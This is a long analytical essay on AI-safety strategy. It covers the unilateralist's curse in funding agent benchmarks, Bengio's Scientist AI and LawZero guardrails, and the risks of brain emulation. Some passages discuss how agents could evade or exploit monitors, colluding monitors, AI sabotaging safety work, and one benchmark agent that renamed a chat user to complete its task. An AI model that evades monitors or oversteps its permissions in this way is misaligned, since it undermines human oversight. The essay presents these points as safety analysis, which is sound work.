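Bostrom and colleagues discuss two remedies besides adjusting one's own estimate. The first is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning, which may bring their estimates together. This takes time and may be impossible if people don't know who else could act or if the information is itself dangerous. The second is to defer to the group when acting, even while disagreeing in private. Someone can defer by following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or going ahead only if they think a majority would approve.

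Voting works well in the model. If five people vote on the harmful project, a majority wrongly approves it only about 3 percent of the time, compared with a 58 percent chance that at least one goes ahead when each can act alone. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would cut the chance to 16 percent, because only that person's error would matter. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974, when they paused research on combining DNA from different organisms. The pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

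Cotra's survey combined a vote with some sharing of evidence. The simplest vote in Bostrom and colleagues' paper includes only people who can take the step, but most of the people Cotra asked could not have funded such a programme themselves. There is good reason to ask more widely, because people who think a step is harmful may never have acquired the means to take it. A vote among only those who can take it will therefore lean towards action. One could also argue for asking everyone the step would affect, which raises the separate question of whether specialists may decide for the public.

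The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If five people each have a veto, the chance that at least one blocks a good project with V\* = +1 is again 58 percent. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this power over most resolutions, and Bostrom and colleagues think some vetoes reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Similarly, if an agreement to keep AI reasoning readable needs every leading company to join, one company that overestimates the downsides can block it.

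The voting rule therefore matters as much as the decision to consult. If Cotra had required unanimous approval, the one person who leaned negative could have stopped a programme that 25 others favoured. She had said beforehand that she wanted to know whether a majority of informed people would want to stop it.

### Do people already correct for it?

The model assumes that people act on a naive estimate, which sensible people might not do. Economists have argued that fully rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by lowering their bids, and Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could avoid the unilateralist's curse in the same way, without talking to one another. But each person would need a good idea of how many others could act, how reliable everyone's evidence was and how the others were making their decisions. Few people could do this calculation for a real project,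 whose value is hard to express as a single number.

Experiments suggest that people only partly correct for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants in total. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Those who could impose an outcome shared a goal but had different information about whether the outcome would further it.

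People often imposed an outcome when their own information suggested it was only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an outcome that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed outcomes too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, fear of responsibility made them impose outcomes less often.

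This fear is an unreliable substitute for the correction in the model. It depends on who will be blamed, and someone can reduce it without learning anything about the project, for example by getting colleagues to approve it. A survey like Cotra's could also reduce the fear, since 25 favourable replies would spread the responsibility. The survey would still improve the decision if she was willing to cancel the programme after a bad result.

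Critics of the principle of deferring to others also point out that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the more awkward example of Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

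Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. They add that a wider vote might also have supported Ellsberg, because many people outside the government would have wanted to read the papers, and that in societies that strongly discouraged independent thinking, the curse may have usefully offset the pressure to conform. They suspect that this pressure is now weak in science, which rewards people for being original and first. If they are right, the curse is more dangerous for scientists today than it was for Galileo's contemporaries.

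The working paper also considers whether humanity was simply lucky. The many past successes of defying others may all have depended on the same assumption, that new knowledge would turn out to be good for people. If so, they count as only one piece of evidence that defying others works. People who think AI could be catastrophic are predicting that this assumption will eventually prove false.

Another objection in the working paper is that deference makes already powerful groups more effective. Society may be better off if the members of a criminal cartel can't coordinate. Similarly, if the largest AI companies and funders all deferred to one another, they would make fewer rash decisions, but an outsider with a good reason to disagree would find it harder to influence them.

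### What the programme paid for

Cotra went ahead, and Open Philanthropy invited applications in November 2023. The rules excluded projects mainly aimed at designing better agents, but applicants had to run at least one agent on their benchmark and could improve an agent incidentally. The slides for the launch event, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggested keeping some benchmarks private to limit any speed-up. The programme closed in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

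That month, a forum user called defun published a complaint, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (2024). Two of the grants had gone to professors who were also developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton received about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark, and Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon about $550,000 to test agents on the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was an open-source coding agent called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands.

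Max Nadeau, who helped run the programme, had said at the launch that grantees would spend most of their effort on measurement and some on building capable agents. Someone who replied to defun thought it could be right to pay a researcher for useful work even if that researcher also did harmful work, especially since it is easy to check whether someone has delivered a good benchmark. The commenter conceded that a benchmark could speed up research by giving people a target, but suggested that developers would otherwise have aimed at some other benchmark.

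The Carnegie Mellon project shows how closely measuring agents can be tied to improving them. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), who thank Open Philanthropy for a grant, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks, internal websites and coworkers played by language models. The best agent finished 30 percent of the tasks. In one case that would interest a safety researcher, an agent that couldn't find the right person on the company's chat system renamed another user to match.

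Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenHands and offered the results as a baseline for developing better models and agents. They found agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks that people find easier. They suspected this was partly because developers had concentrated on coding, which several well-known benchmarks measure. If so, a benchmark for office work could draw developers toward office work. This is only a hypothesis, but it comes from a team the programme seems to have funded, and it describes the sort of side effect Cotra expected.

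A second project came even closer to improving agents directly. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce training data for coding agents by putting bugs into working programs. Creating its 50,000 tasks cost $1,360. A model trained on solutions to some of these tasks solved 40.2 percent of the problems in a standard coding test, up from about 7 percent. This was a record for models whose weights anyone can download. Yang and colleagues, several of them at Princeton, thank both Open Philanthropy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding. They don't specify the grant, so it's unclear from the paper whether the benchmark programme paid for any of the work.

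Even if it did, the effect on AI progress was probably small. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that other open coding agents had passed 62 percent on the same test by February 2026. In a controlled comparison in that paper, models trained on SWE-smith's data did slightly worse than models trained on a much smaller, older collection of real problems. Many other teams were working on coding agents for commercial reasons and would probably have made similar contributions soon.

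The benefits are easier to trace, at least at the first step. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes a $2.9 million grant to test agents' hacking abilities. In its call for a second programme in 2025, Coefficient Giving reports that the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes used two of the first programme's benchmarks, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days, and LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use in research.

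Official testers evidently found these benchmarks useful, and without the programme they might have had worse ones. But this doesn't show that anyone acted on the results. To answer Soares, the programme's defenders would need a case in which a result led a company to delay a model or add a safeguard, or led a government to change a rule. The benchmarks also became outdated quickly. By early 2025, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that Coefficient Giving cites.

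The second programme focused on abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as hacking, automating AI research and evading human oversight. Jonathan Uesato, one of Cotra's respondents, had said in 2023 that he was even more confident about this kind of test, because it was more about safety and did less to advance AI in general. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025) describes one of the new grants, $3.4 million for a benchmark that covers every stage of a cyberattack.

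The survey left out opportunity cost, so a respondent could call the programme positive and still think the money should have gone elsewhere. Opportunity cost may have been a larger concern than any speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was among the most favourable respondents, put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50 percent. One reader went through the funder's public database in 2024 and counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022. The count was rough, because the reader sorted most grants by name and the year wasn't over. Someone from the funder replied that the database was incomplete and that good tests can persuade people to invest in safeguards.

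### How well the model fits steering

The model assumes that everyone's errors are independent. People who worry about AI risk often read the same arguments, attend the same events and apply to the same funders, so their errors are likely to be related. Related errors weaken the curse, because if everyone makes the same mistake, adding people doesn't make it more likely that somebody will be too optimistic. They also make voting a weaker remedy.

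Suppose again that five people are considering a harmful project with V\* = −1, but each person's error now has a part shared by all five and a part unique to that person. The total spread of the errors stays the same.

| How related the errors are | At least one of five acts | Majority of five wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Half of the variance shared | 41% | 11% |
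| Identical | 16% | 16% |

When the errors are identical, consulting others achieves nothing, since five people are repeating one opinion.

Shared errors also limit how much one can learn from Cotra's 30 replies. If the programme had a true value of −1 and the errors were independent, only about five of the 30 respondents should have thought it positive. Twenty-five favourable replies would be almost impossible, so getting them would practically prove that the programme was not that harmful. If the errors were shared, one widespread mistake, such as assuming that governments would act on clear warnings, could easily produce 25 favourable replies.

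Cotra asked respondents how independent their views were, and 25 of the 30 rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5. The question measured whether they deferred to others, but people who think a question through for themselves can still reach the same wrong answer from the same evidence. Asking another 30 people like them would have helped less than asking a few whose mistakes were likely to be different, such as economists who study how benchmarks affect investment, or researchers who build agents commercially.

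In the model, one person's decision is also enough to bring about the result. That is true of publishing a dangerous discovery, but one actor rarely decides which AI paradigm is used. A foundation can pay for a new design, but companies have to adopt it. If adoption required at least three of five companies to judge independently that a harmful design was good for the world, the chance of this happening would be about 3 percent, the same as for a mistaken majority vote.

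Real companies mostly adopt designs they expect to make money, so the need for adoption helps prevent unprofitable mistakes but does little to stop profitable ones. The curse is therefore most relevant to steps that one group can take alone, that nobody can reverse, and that make a technology more attractive to companies. Publishing the RLHF method in 2017 was such a step, whatever its overall value, and so is releasing training data for coding agents. Funding a slow and transparent design that companies may well ignore carries much less of this risk.

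For ordinary grants, more people may be able to act than it seems, because a researcher whom one funder rejects can apply to another. If ten funders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly supporting it, the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. Funders could reduce this risk by telling one another why they turned a project down. But one influential funder's mistaken rejection could then stop a good project everywhere.

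Few organisations could have offered $25 million for agent benchmarks in 2023, so the curse was probably a smaller danger for Cotra's programme as a whole than for the individual projects within it. With only two possible funders, the model implies a need for moderate extra caution, and a large majority in favour was a reasonable way to meet that need. The harder decisions came later, when staff had to judge whether a particular team would mostly measure agents or mostly improve them. Cotra's respondents could not vote on those decisions because they had seen only a four-page description of the kinds of projects she might fund.

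## Scientist AI: a safer design that must also compete

A slow, transparent design that companies ignore is unlikely to speed up AI, but it doesn't make anyone safer either. To get companies to adopt it, its developers have to make it more capable, and rivals may copy what those developers learn but leave out the safety. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is trying to escape this competitiveness trap with a design called Scientist AI.

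### How Scientist AI is meant to work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities.

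The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the more briefly it can be stated. Each extra bit of length halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The inference machine is a neural network that estimates the probability of an answer by taking a weighted average over the theories.

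This averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose a theory with 70 percent of the weight gives an action a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, and a theory with the other 30 percent gives it a 40 percent chance. The average is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127

A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report a risk of 1 percent, but Scientist AI would report almost 13 percent.

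The inference machine could practise on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Its rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules. The real world's rules are harder to find, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

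Human writing contains lies and mistakes, so LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system, plans to label the training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the labels mark measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it, and a flat Earth is only one possible explanation.

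Another rule, consequence invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after the system gives an answer. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor could learn to do the same if training rewarded it for forecasting events it could influence. LawZero would instead score it only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data.

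Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI. As a research aid, it would propose theories and identify the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. As a guardrail, it would estimate whether another AI's proposed action could cause harm, and software would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. It could also help researchers work out whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely.

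The system would also screen its own answers. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, then a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

### LawZero's progress

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal argument that the design is safe. It argues that, under certain conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor that pursues dangerous goals. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training penalises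 the errors this would require.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument rests on assumptions that still need experimental tests, and that it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

LawZero soon received support for larger experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

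In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He said it would also retrain larger existing models, which would be more useful but would lose the mathematical guarantee.

Measuring whether Scientist AI training makes models less capable has already proved difficult. LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training might therefore be weak evidence that the method itself reduces ability. Companies deciding whether to switch will probably care more about benchmark comparisons than about the formal argument.

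### The trap in numbers

Suppose that a safer design would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the leading developers adopted it. A weak version, far behind its rivals, has a 2 percent chance of adoption. A strong version that nearly matches them has a 30 percent chance. These numbers are invented. The expected reductions in risk are

weak: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points

strong: 0.30 × 10 = 3 points

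Building the strong version may also produce better training methods or data that other developers can use in dangerous systems. Without this capability spillover, the strong version would be fifteen times as valuable as the weak one. If the spillover raises the risk by s points, the strong version's net benefit is 3 − s. Assuming the weak version has no spillover, the strong one is the better choice only if s is below 2.8. If s is above 3, building the strong version increases the risk overall.

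The spillover does harm even if nobody adopts the design. If s is 2, the world has a 30 percent chance of ending up 8 points safer and a 70 percent chance of ending up 2 points less safe. The average is a gain of 1 point, so the project is a good bet even though it will probably backfire.

Adopters might also remove the safeguards to keep up with rivals. The last column of this table assumes that half of them would, and that those who did would get no safety benefit from the design.

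| Spillover cost | Net benefit if adopters keep the safeguards | Net benefit if half remove them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +3 | +1.5 |
| 1 point | +2 | +0.5 |
| 2 points | +1 | −0.5 |
| 3 points | 0 | −1.5 |

Nobody knows how large the spillover from Scientist AI will be. LawZero's budget is tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on AI, which suggests the effect will be small. But RLHF was cheap to develop too, and it made commercial models much more useful.

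The labelled data is probably the part that others could most easily reuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to release its data-processing system soon. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models, because it would reason in a more structured way and learn causal relationships that still hold in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, a company might train an ordinary agent on the labelled data and get some of the benefit without giving up reinforcement learning.

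Copying might also spread some of the safety benefit, if the labels made ordinary models more honest. LawZero could test this by training a small model on the labelled data with the usual objective. If the model became more capable but no more honest, publishing the data-processing system would be riskier.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but customers also care about speed, cost and how often a system refuses to help. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, doubted that the design would be more capable, because companies would presumably be investing in it if it were. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too focused on small improvements to their current methods to give a different one much attention. If he is right about the companies, they might not adopt even a design that performed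 as well as its rivals.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Scaffolding can turn the predictor into an agent, as it does with a language model. A simple program repeatedly queries the predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve a goal, then carries out the action with the highest probability.

Suppose three actions have a 40, 55 and 70 percent chance of success, and the predictor gives them a 0.1, 0.1 and 8 percent chance of causing serious harm. A program that rejects any action with more than a 1 percent risk of harm would choose the second. Without that check, it would choose the third. The 15-percentage-point difference in the chance of success is a small example of the competitiveness penalty, and anyone who controls the program can avoid it by removing the check.

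In 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated this conversion mainly as a danger. They proposed security measures, laws, and a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, and said that technical solutions alone would not be enough.

By 2026 Bengio was planning to build an agent as the next step after the guardrail. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained the idea better, because he had put so much emphasis on predictors without goals when "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". Competitive pressure has therefore already influenced the plan, although Bengio thinks agents built on the predictor can keep its safety.

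He argues that LawZero would control both the part that chooses actions and the part that checks them. One network would do both jobs and also estimate how much to trust its own answers. Training would stop the agent from exploiting cases where the estimate of harm was unreliable.

This is a reasonable answer for an agent that LawZero builds itself, though the 2026 safety argument doesn't yet cover such an agent. It doesn't help if somebody else obtains the predictor and leaves out the check. Bengio accepts that people could remove the guardrail, and wants international agreements to address this. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the consequences of the proposal succeeding haven't been thought through, and that it would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

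### Does a guardrail have to match the system it guards?

The 2025 proposal says the guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get round it. If the guardrail therefore has to be as capable as the leading agents, LawZero would have to match their capabilities even if it built only a guardrail.

Bengio has since said that a guardrail needs less computing power than a full agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But in the same interview he warned that a smarter agent could find gaps in a small monitor. He also agreed that building a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power required. That is a substantial disadvantage, though much smaller than the tenfold efficiency gain researchers guessed latent reasoning might bring.

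How capable the guardrail must be probably depends on how the agent learns. A specialised guardrail may be enough for an agent that hasn't practised evading it. But an agent trained on the guardrail's past decisions could learn which harmful actions the guardrail tends to miss. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect, and he proposes training the agent and the guardrail together. However, LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for agents that other companies have already trained, so it can't rely on joint training.

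A weaker guardrail could still be useful. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which is odd if the company doesn't fully trust the model. A monitor built differently might be less likely to share the agent's faults or cover for it.

### Can a different paradigm keep up?

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who criticised Astra, doubts that anyone can steer the field away from today's generative models and agents toward something safer. He thinks it would be very hard to make a substantially different and safer paradigm competitive enough, though he doesn't assume that powerful AI will simply extend current methods. He has more hope for other approaches that seem easier to carry out. Another participant in the same discussion thought that, with perhaps five years left, even fairly different approaches were very unlikely to catch up.

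One participant replied that a safer alternative can be useful before anyone adopts it. Companies may ignore signs that their models are misaligned because they have nothing else to switch to, and a workable alternative would make those signs easier to take seriously. Another participant suggested that the alternative need not be finished, because future AI systems could help complete it. That would take fewer resources, but people would have to trust those systems not to sabotage the work.

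A third person compared AI to explosives. Early chemists knew of few explosives, so people who badly needed them used unstable ones. Once chemists had discovered more, people could choose ones that were both stable and powerful. But the chemical industry survived its accidents and kept experimenting, whereas an accident with superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

Bengio responds to doubts like Greenblatt's by arguing that Scientist AI is much closer to current AI than people assume. It can use the same network architectures, most of the same text and nearly the same training techniques. He therefore expects it to cost about as much to train, and thinks it would also benefit from any improvement in areas such as memory. This makes adoption more plausible but also spillover more likely, because if a method fits easily into existing systems, developers can easily borrow parts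 of it.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, has a different plan, called cognitive emulation. It would build AI from small, well-understood parts, using ordinary code wherever possible and tightly limiting what each neural network does. The system would eventually imitate human reasoning in steps that people could follow. Developers would not build a system whose behavior they couldn't predict.

A critic objected that developers often give up legibility, or how easily people can follow a system's workings, for more capability, and would probably do so here too. They might replace five readable steps with one larger call to a language model because it was faster, then do the same elsewhere. Conjecture's side replied that anyone who did this would no longer be following the method, and that the choice was ultimately a matter for governance. The critic thought this was a bad place to rely on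 governance because the line between legible and illegible systems is blurred and the incentive to cross it is huge.

The critic's point is persuasive, since a company could abandon the method through many small changes without ever deciding to. Conjecture had also faced the other side of the dilemma, saying it couldn't afford the computing power or staff for the more fundamental version of its plan, which involved developing a new kind of model.

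Companies founded for safety are under the same pressure. They need leading models to attract customers, pay for research and influence the rest of the industry, so they may speed up the race they wanted to make safer. In Wiblin's paraphrase, Anthropic's position is that its future work probably ought to be illegal, but that others would do it more dangerously if Anthropic stopped. Bengio agreed with that description and called such choices "locally rational", because a company that held back a dangerous model could drop out of the race. In October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The case for staying is that safety researchers at a leading company can study the most capable models and argue against releasing them. But if they can seldom stop a release, they may mainly make the company more competitive.

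### Ways out of the trap

A safer design could start in markets where customers will pay for reliability. Wiblin suggested banking and the military, where a single bad action can be disastrous, and Bengio thought that early versions of Scientist AI would probably be used in such fields. This would bring in money and experience without requiring the design to be the best at everything. But if the main danger comes from the most powerful general agents, a safe system for banks won't reduce it much unless the design later spreads.

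Regulation could impose the competitiveness penalty on everyone by requiring every agent to have a good guardrail, similar to the proposed rules on readable reasoning. Bengio thinks governments would be more willing to pass such rules if someone had shown that AI can be both safe and capable.

That may require LawZero to build a fairly strong system first, with the spillover this involves. A small demonstration would carry less risk, and might be enough if LawZero's model matched ordinary models of the same size. Companies could still object that results from small models may not hold at full scale.

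The least disruptive option is to add the predictor to existing systems as one more monitor. Bengio prioritizes this because companies already use monitors and wouldn't need to change how they train their agents. He doesn't consider it a complete solution, but thinks it could allow time to develop a safer agent.

Companies may take more risks because they trust the guardrail. Suppose an agent has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster and a guardrail halves that to 2 percent. If the company then feels safe enough to release an agent with a 12 percent chance, the guardrail lowers the risk only to 6 percent, which is worse than the 4 percent risk without a guardrail. A company could guard against this by deciding which agents it would release and only then finding out how well the guardrail performs.

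Bengio would ultimately like a coalition of governments to pay for the full system. Training an agent from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, which LawZero doesn't have, and governments wouldn't need to make a profit from the system. The Canadian and German money is a first step, but governments compete too. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation within a partnership meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology and produce "real capability and shared economic benefit". Bengio himself has suggested that safer AI could give smaller countries bargaining power. He has also suggested that a coalition might use a new paradigm to overtake the leading companies, though it would have to build the strong version to do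 so.

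## Brain emulation: aiming at one technology and getting another

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in fine detail and running its structure as a computer program. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that this might be a better route to superintelligence than AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained that promoting it could backfire because researchers trying to copy a whole brain might first learn enough to build brain-inspired AI. Such AI would borrow some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person, and he thought it might be the most dangerous kind. Unlike capability spillover, which speeds up the technology that companies are already building, this push would produce a different technology.

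### What an emulation would copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. First, researchers record the activity of a living brain. Second, after death, they preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice through a microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. Third, researchers write a program in which simulated neurons connect in the same way, and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

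An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behavior as well as the behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

An accurate emulation would start with the motives of the person scanned, so nobody would have to write human values into a reward function or hope that training produced them. It might also think faster than a person, and many copies of it could work on AI safety at once.

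Bostrom doubted that these benefits were as large as they seemed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his argument. People know roughly how human minds behave, but not how a modified emulation would behave. A copy accurate enough to do paid work might still not keep the person's values, and human values don't guarantee kindness. Some people also expected emulations to slow the transition to superintelligence, but Bostrom thought this was unclear. He thought a slower transition would allow more time to react but could leave several rival powers competing.

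### Why partial success could be worse than failure

Technology coupling means that advancing one technology predictably advances another. Bostrom thought emulation and brain-inspired AI were coupled. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic [brain-inspired] AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

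If developers worked out how the brain learns, they could build a capable system without the parts of the brain that produce compassion. The system would lack the human motives that make emulation attractive. It would also be harder to align than synthetic AI (AI designed without copying the brain) because it would be messier.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* (2026) argues that knowledge of the brain will come in pieces, because some features are much easier to measure and model than others. AI developers can use whichever pieces work, but an emulation needs nearly all of them before anyone can trust it to have human values. The essay concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

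Emulation researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole system performs well. This would make the system more capable but less like the person being emulated. It might match a human for 30 seconds and then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect.

The essay considers three ways to avoid the problem. A single secret project could keep its partial results from AI developers, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years. Researchers could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one. Researchers could also make a copy without the slow changes in neurons that allow learning. This copy would be safer to develop, but it couldn't form new memories or ideas, and according to the essay, it would probably be about as useful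 as a language model.

### A funding push in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a foundation funds emulation research, which makes emulation 5 percentage points more likely to arrive first, brain-inspired AI 10 points more likely, and synthetic AI 15 points less likely.

| What arrives first | Risk of catastrophe | Chance without the push | Chance with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 10% | 5% | 10% |
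| Synthetic AI | 30% | 80% | 65% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 50% | 15% | 25% |

The total risk is

without the push: 0.05 × 10 + 0.80 × 30 + 0.15 × 50 = 32%

with the push: 0.10 × 10 + 0.65 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 33%

The push doubles the chance of the safest outcome but raises the overall risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Moving 5 points of probability from synthetic AI to emulation cuts the risk by 1 point, while moving 10 points to brain-inspired AI adds 2.

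With these probabilities, the push leaves the total risk unchanged if brain-inspired AI has a 40 percent risk, and lowers it by half a percentage point if that figure is 35 percent. Bostrom thought people who were pessimistic about controlling AI had more reason to promote emulation, and the calculation supports this. If synthetic AI has a 45 percent risk and the other figures stay as in the table, the push lowers the total by 1.25 points.

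More generally, a push like this does harm when

rise in brain-inspired AI × its extra risk > rise in emulation × its risk reduction

where both risks are relative to synthetic AI. A funder should therefore judge a push by everything it makes more likely, including results nobody wanted. A foundation that measured only progress towards emulation would count this programme as a success.

### The second transition

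Even if emulation came first, somebody might build synthetic AI afterwards, and the world would then go through two dangerous transitions. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that emulation was not a stable resting point but might help people build safe AI.

There are reasons to expect the second transition to be easier than going straight to synthetic AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. They might also be smarter than ordinary people. The group that developed them first might have a long enough lead to work on AI without rushing.

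But these advantages have to outweigh the risk of the first transition. Suppose, as in the table, that emulation has a 10 percent risk, and that the synthetic AI built afterwards has a 15 percent risk. The chance of a catastrophe in one transition or the other is

1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5%

That is still better than 30 percent, but the foundation's push now adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk instead of 1. If the later AI has a risk above about 22 percent, emulation is no safer than going straight to synthetic AI. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he found its overall effect unclear once he included the second.

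### The case that coupling is weak

Defenders of emulation reply that researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, much as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, two long-standing emulation researchers, concluded that such work might not do much to speed up AI.

In an earlier paper, *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the risks of emulation probably depend on the order in which the research happens. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while computers were slower, because its effects would be more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. That order would also weaken the coupling, since AI developers would have less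 knowledge to borrow.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and free software, as long as the computers running emulations could be kept secure. If computers are hopelessly insecure, they thought openness might be more dangerous. The coupling argument is another reason for caution, because open research would give AI developers every partial result as soon as it appeared.

The photocopier defence works only if researchers can collect nearly all the information they need. In practice, they plan to infer some of it. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying small animals to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then using those rules to fill in what nobody can record in larger brains. This may be the most realistic route to emulation, but it requires the kind of understanding that, according to the defence, researchers can do without.

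### How close emulation is

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Mapping has advanced fastest. Researchers have complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But the largest detailed map of human tissue covers a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain. When the report came out, people had fully checked only 104 of the map's about 16,000 neurons.

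Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. The most anyone has managed is about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. The best models of the worm reproduce simple movements but can't learn, although scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades.

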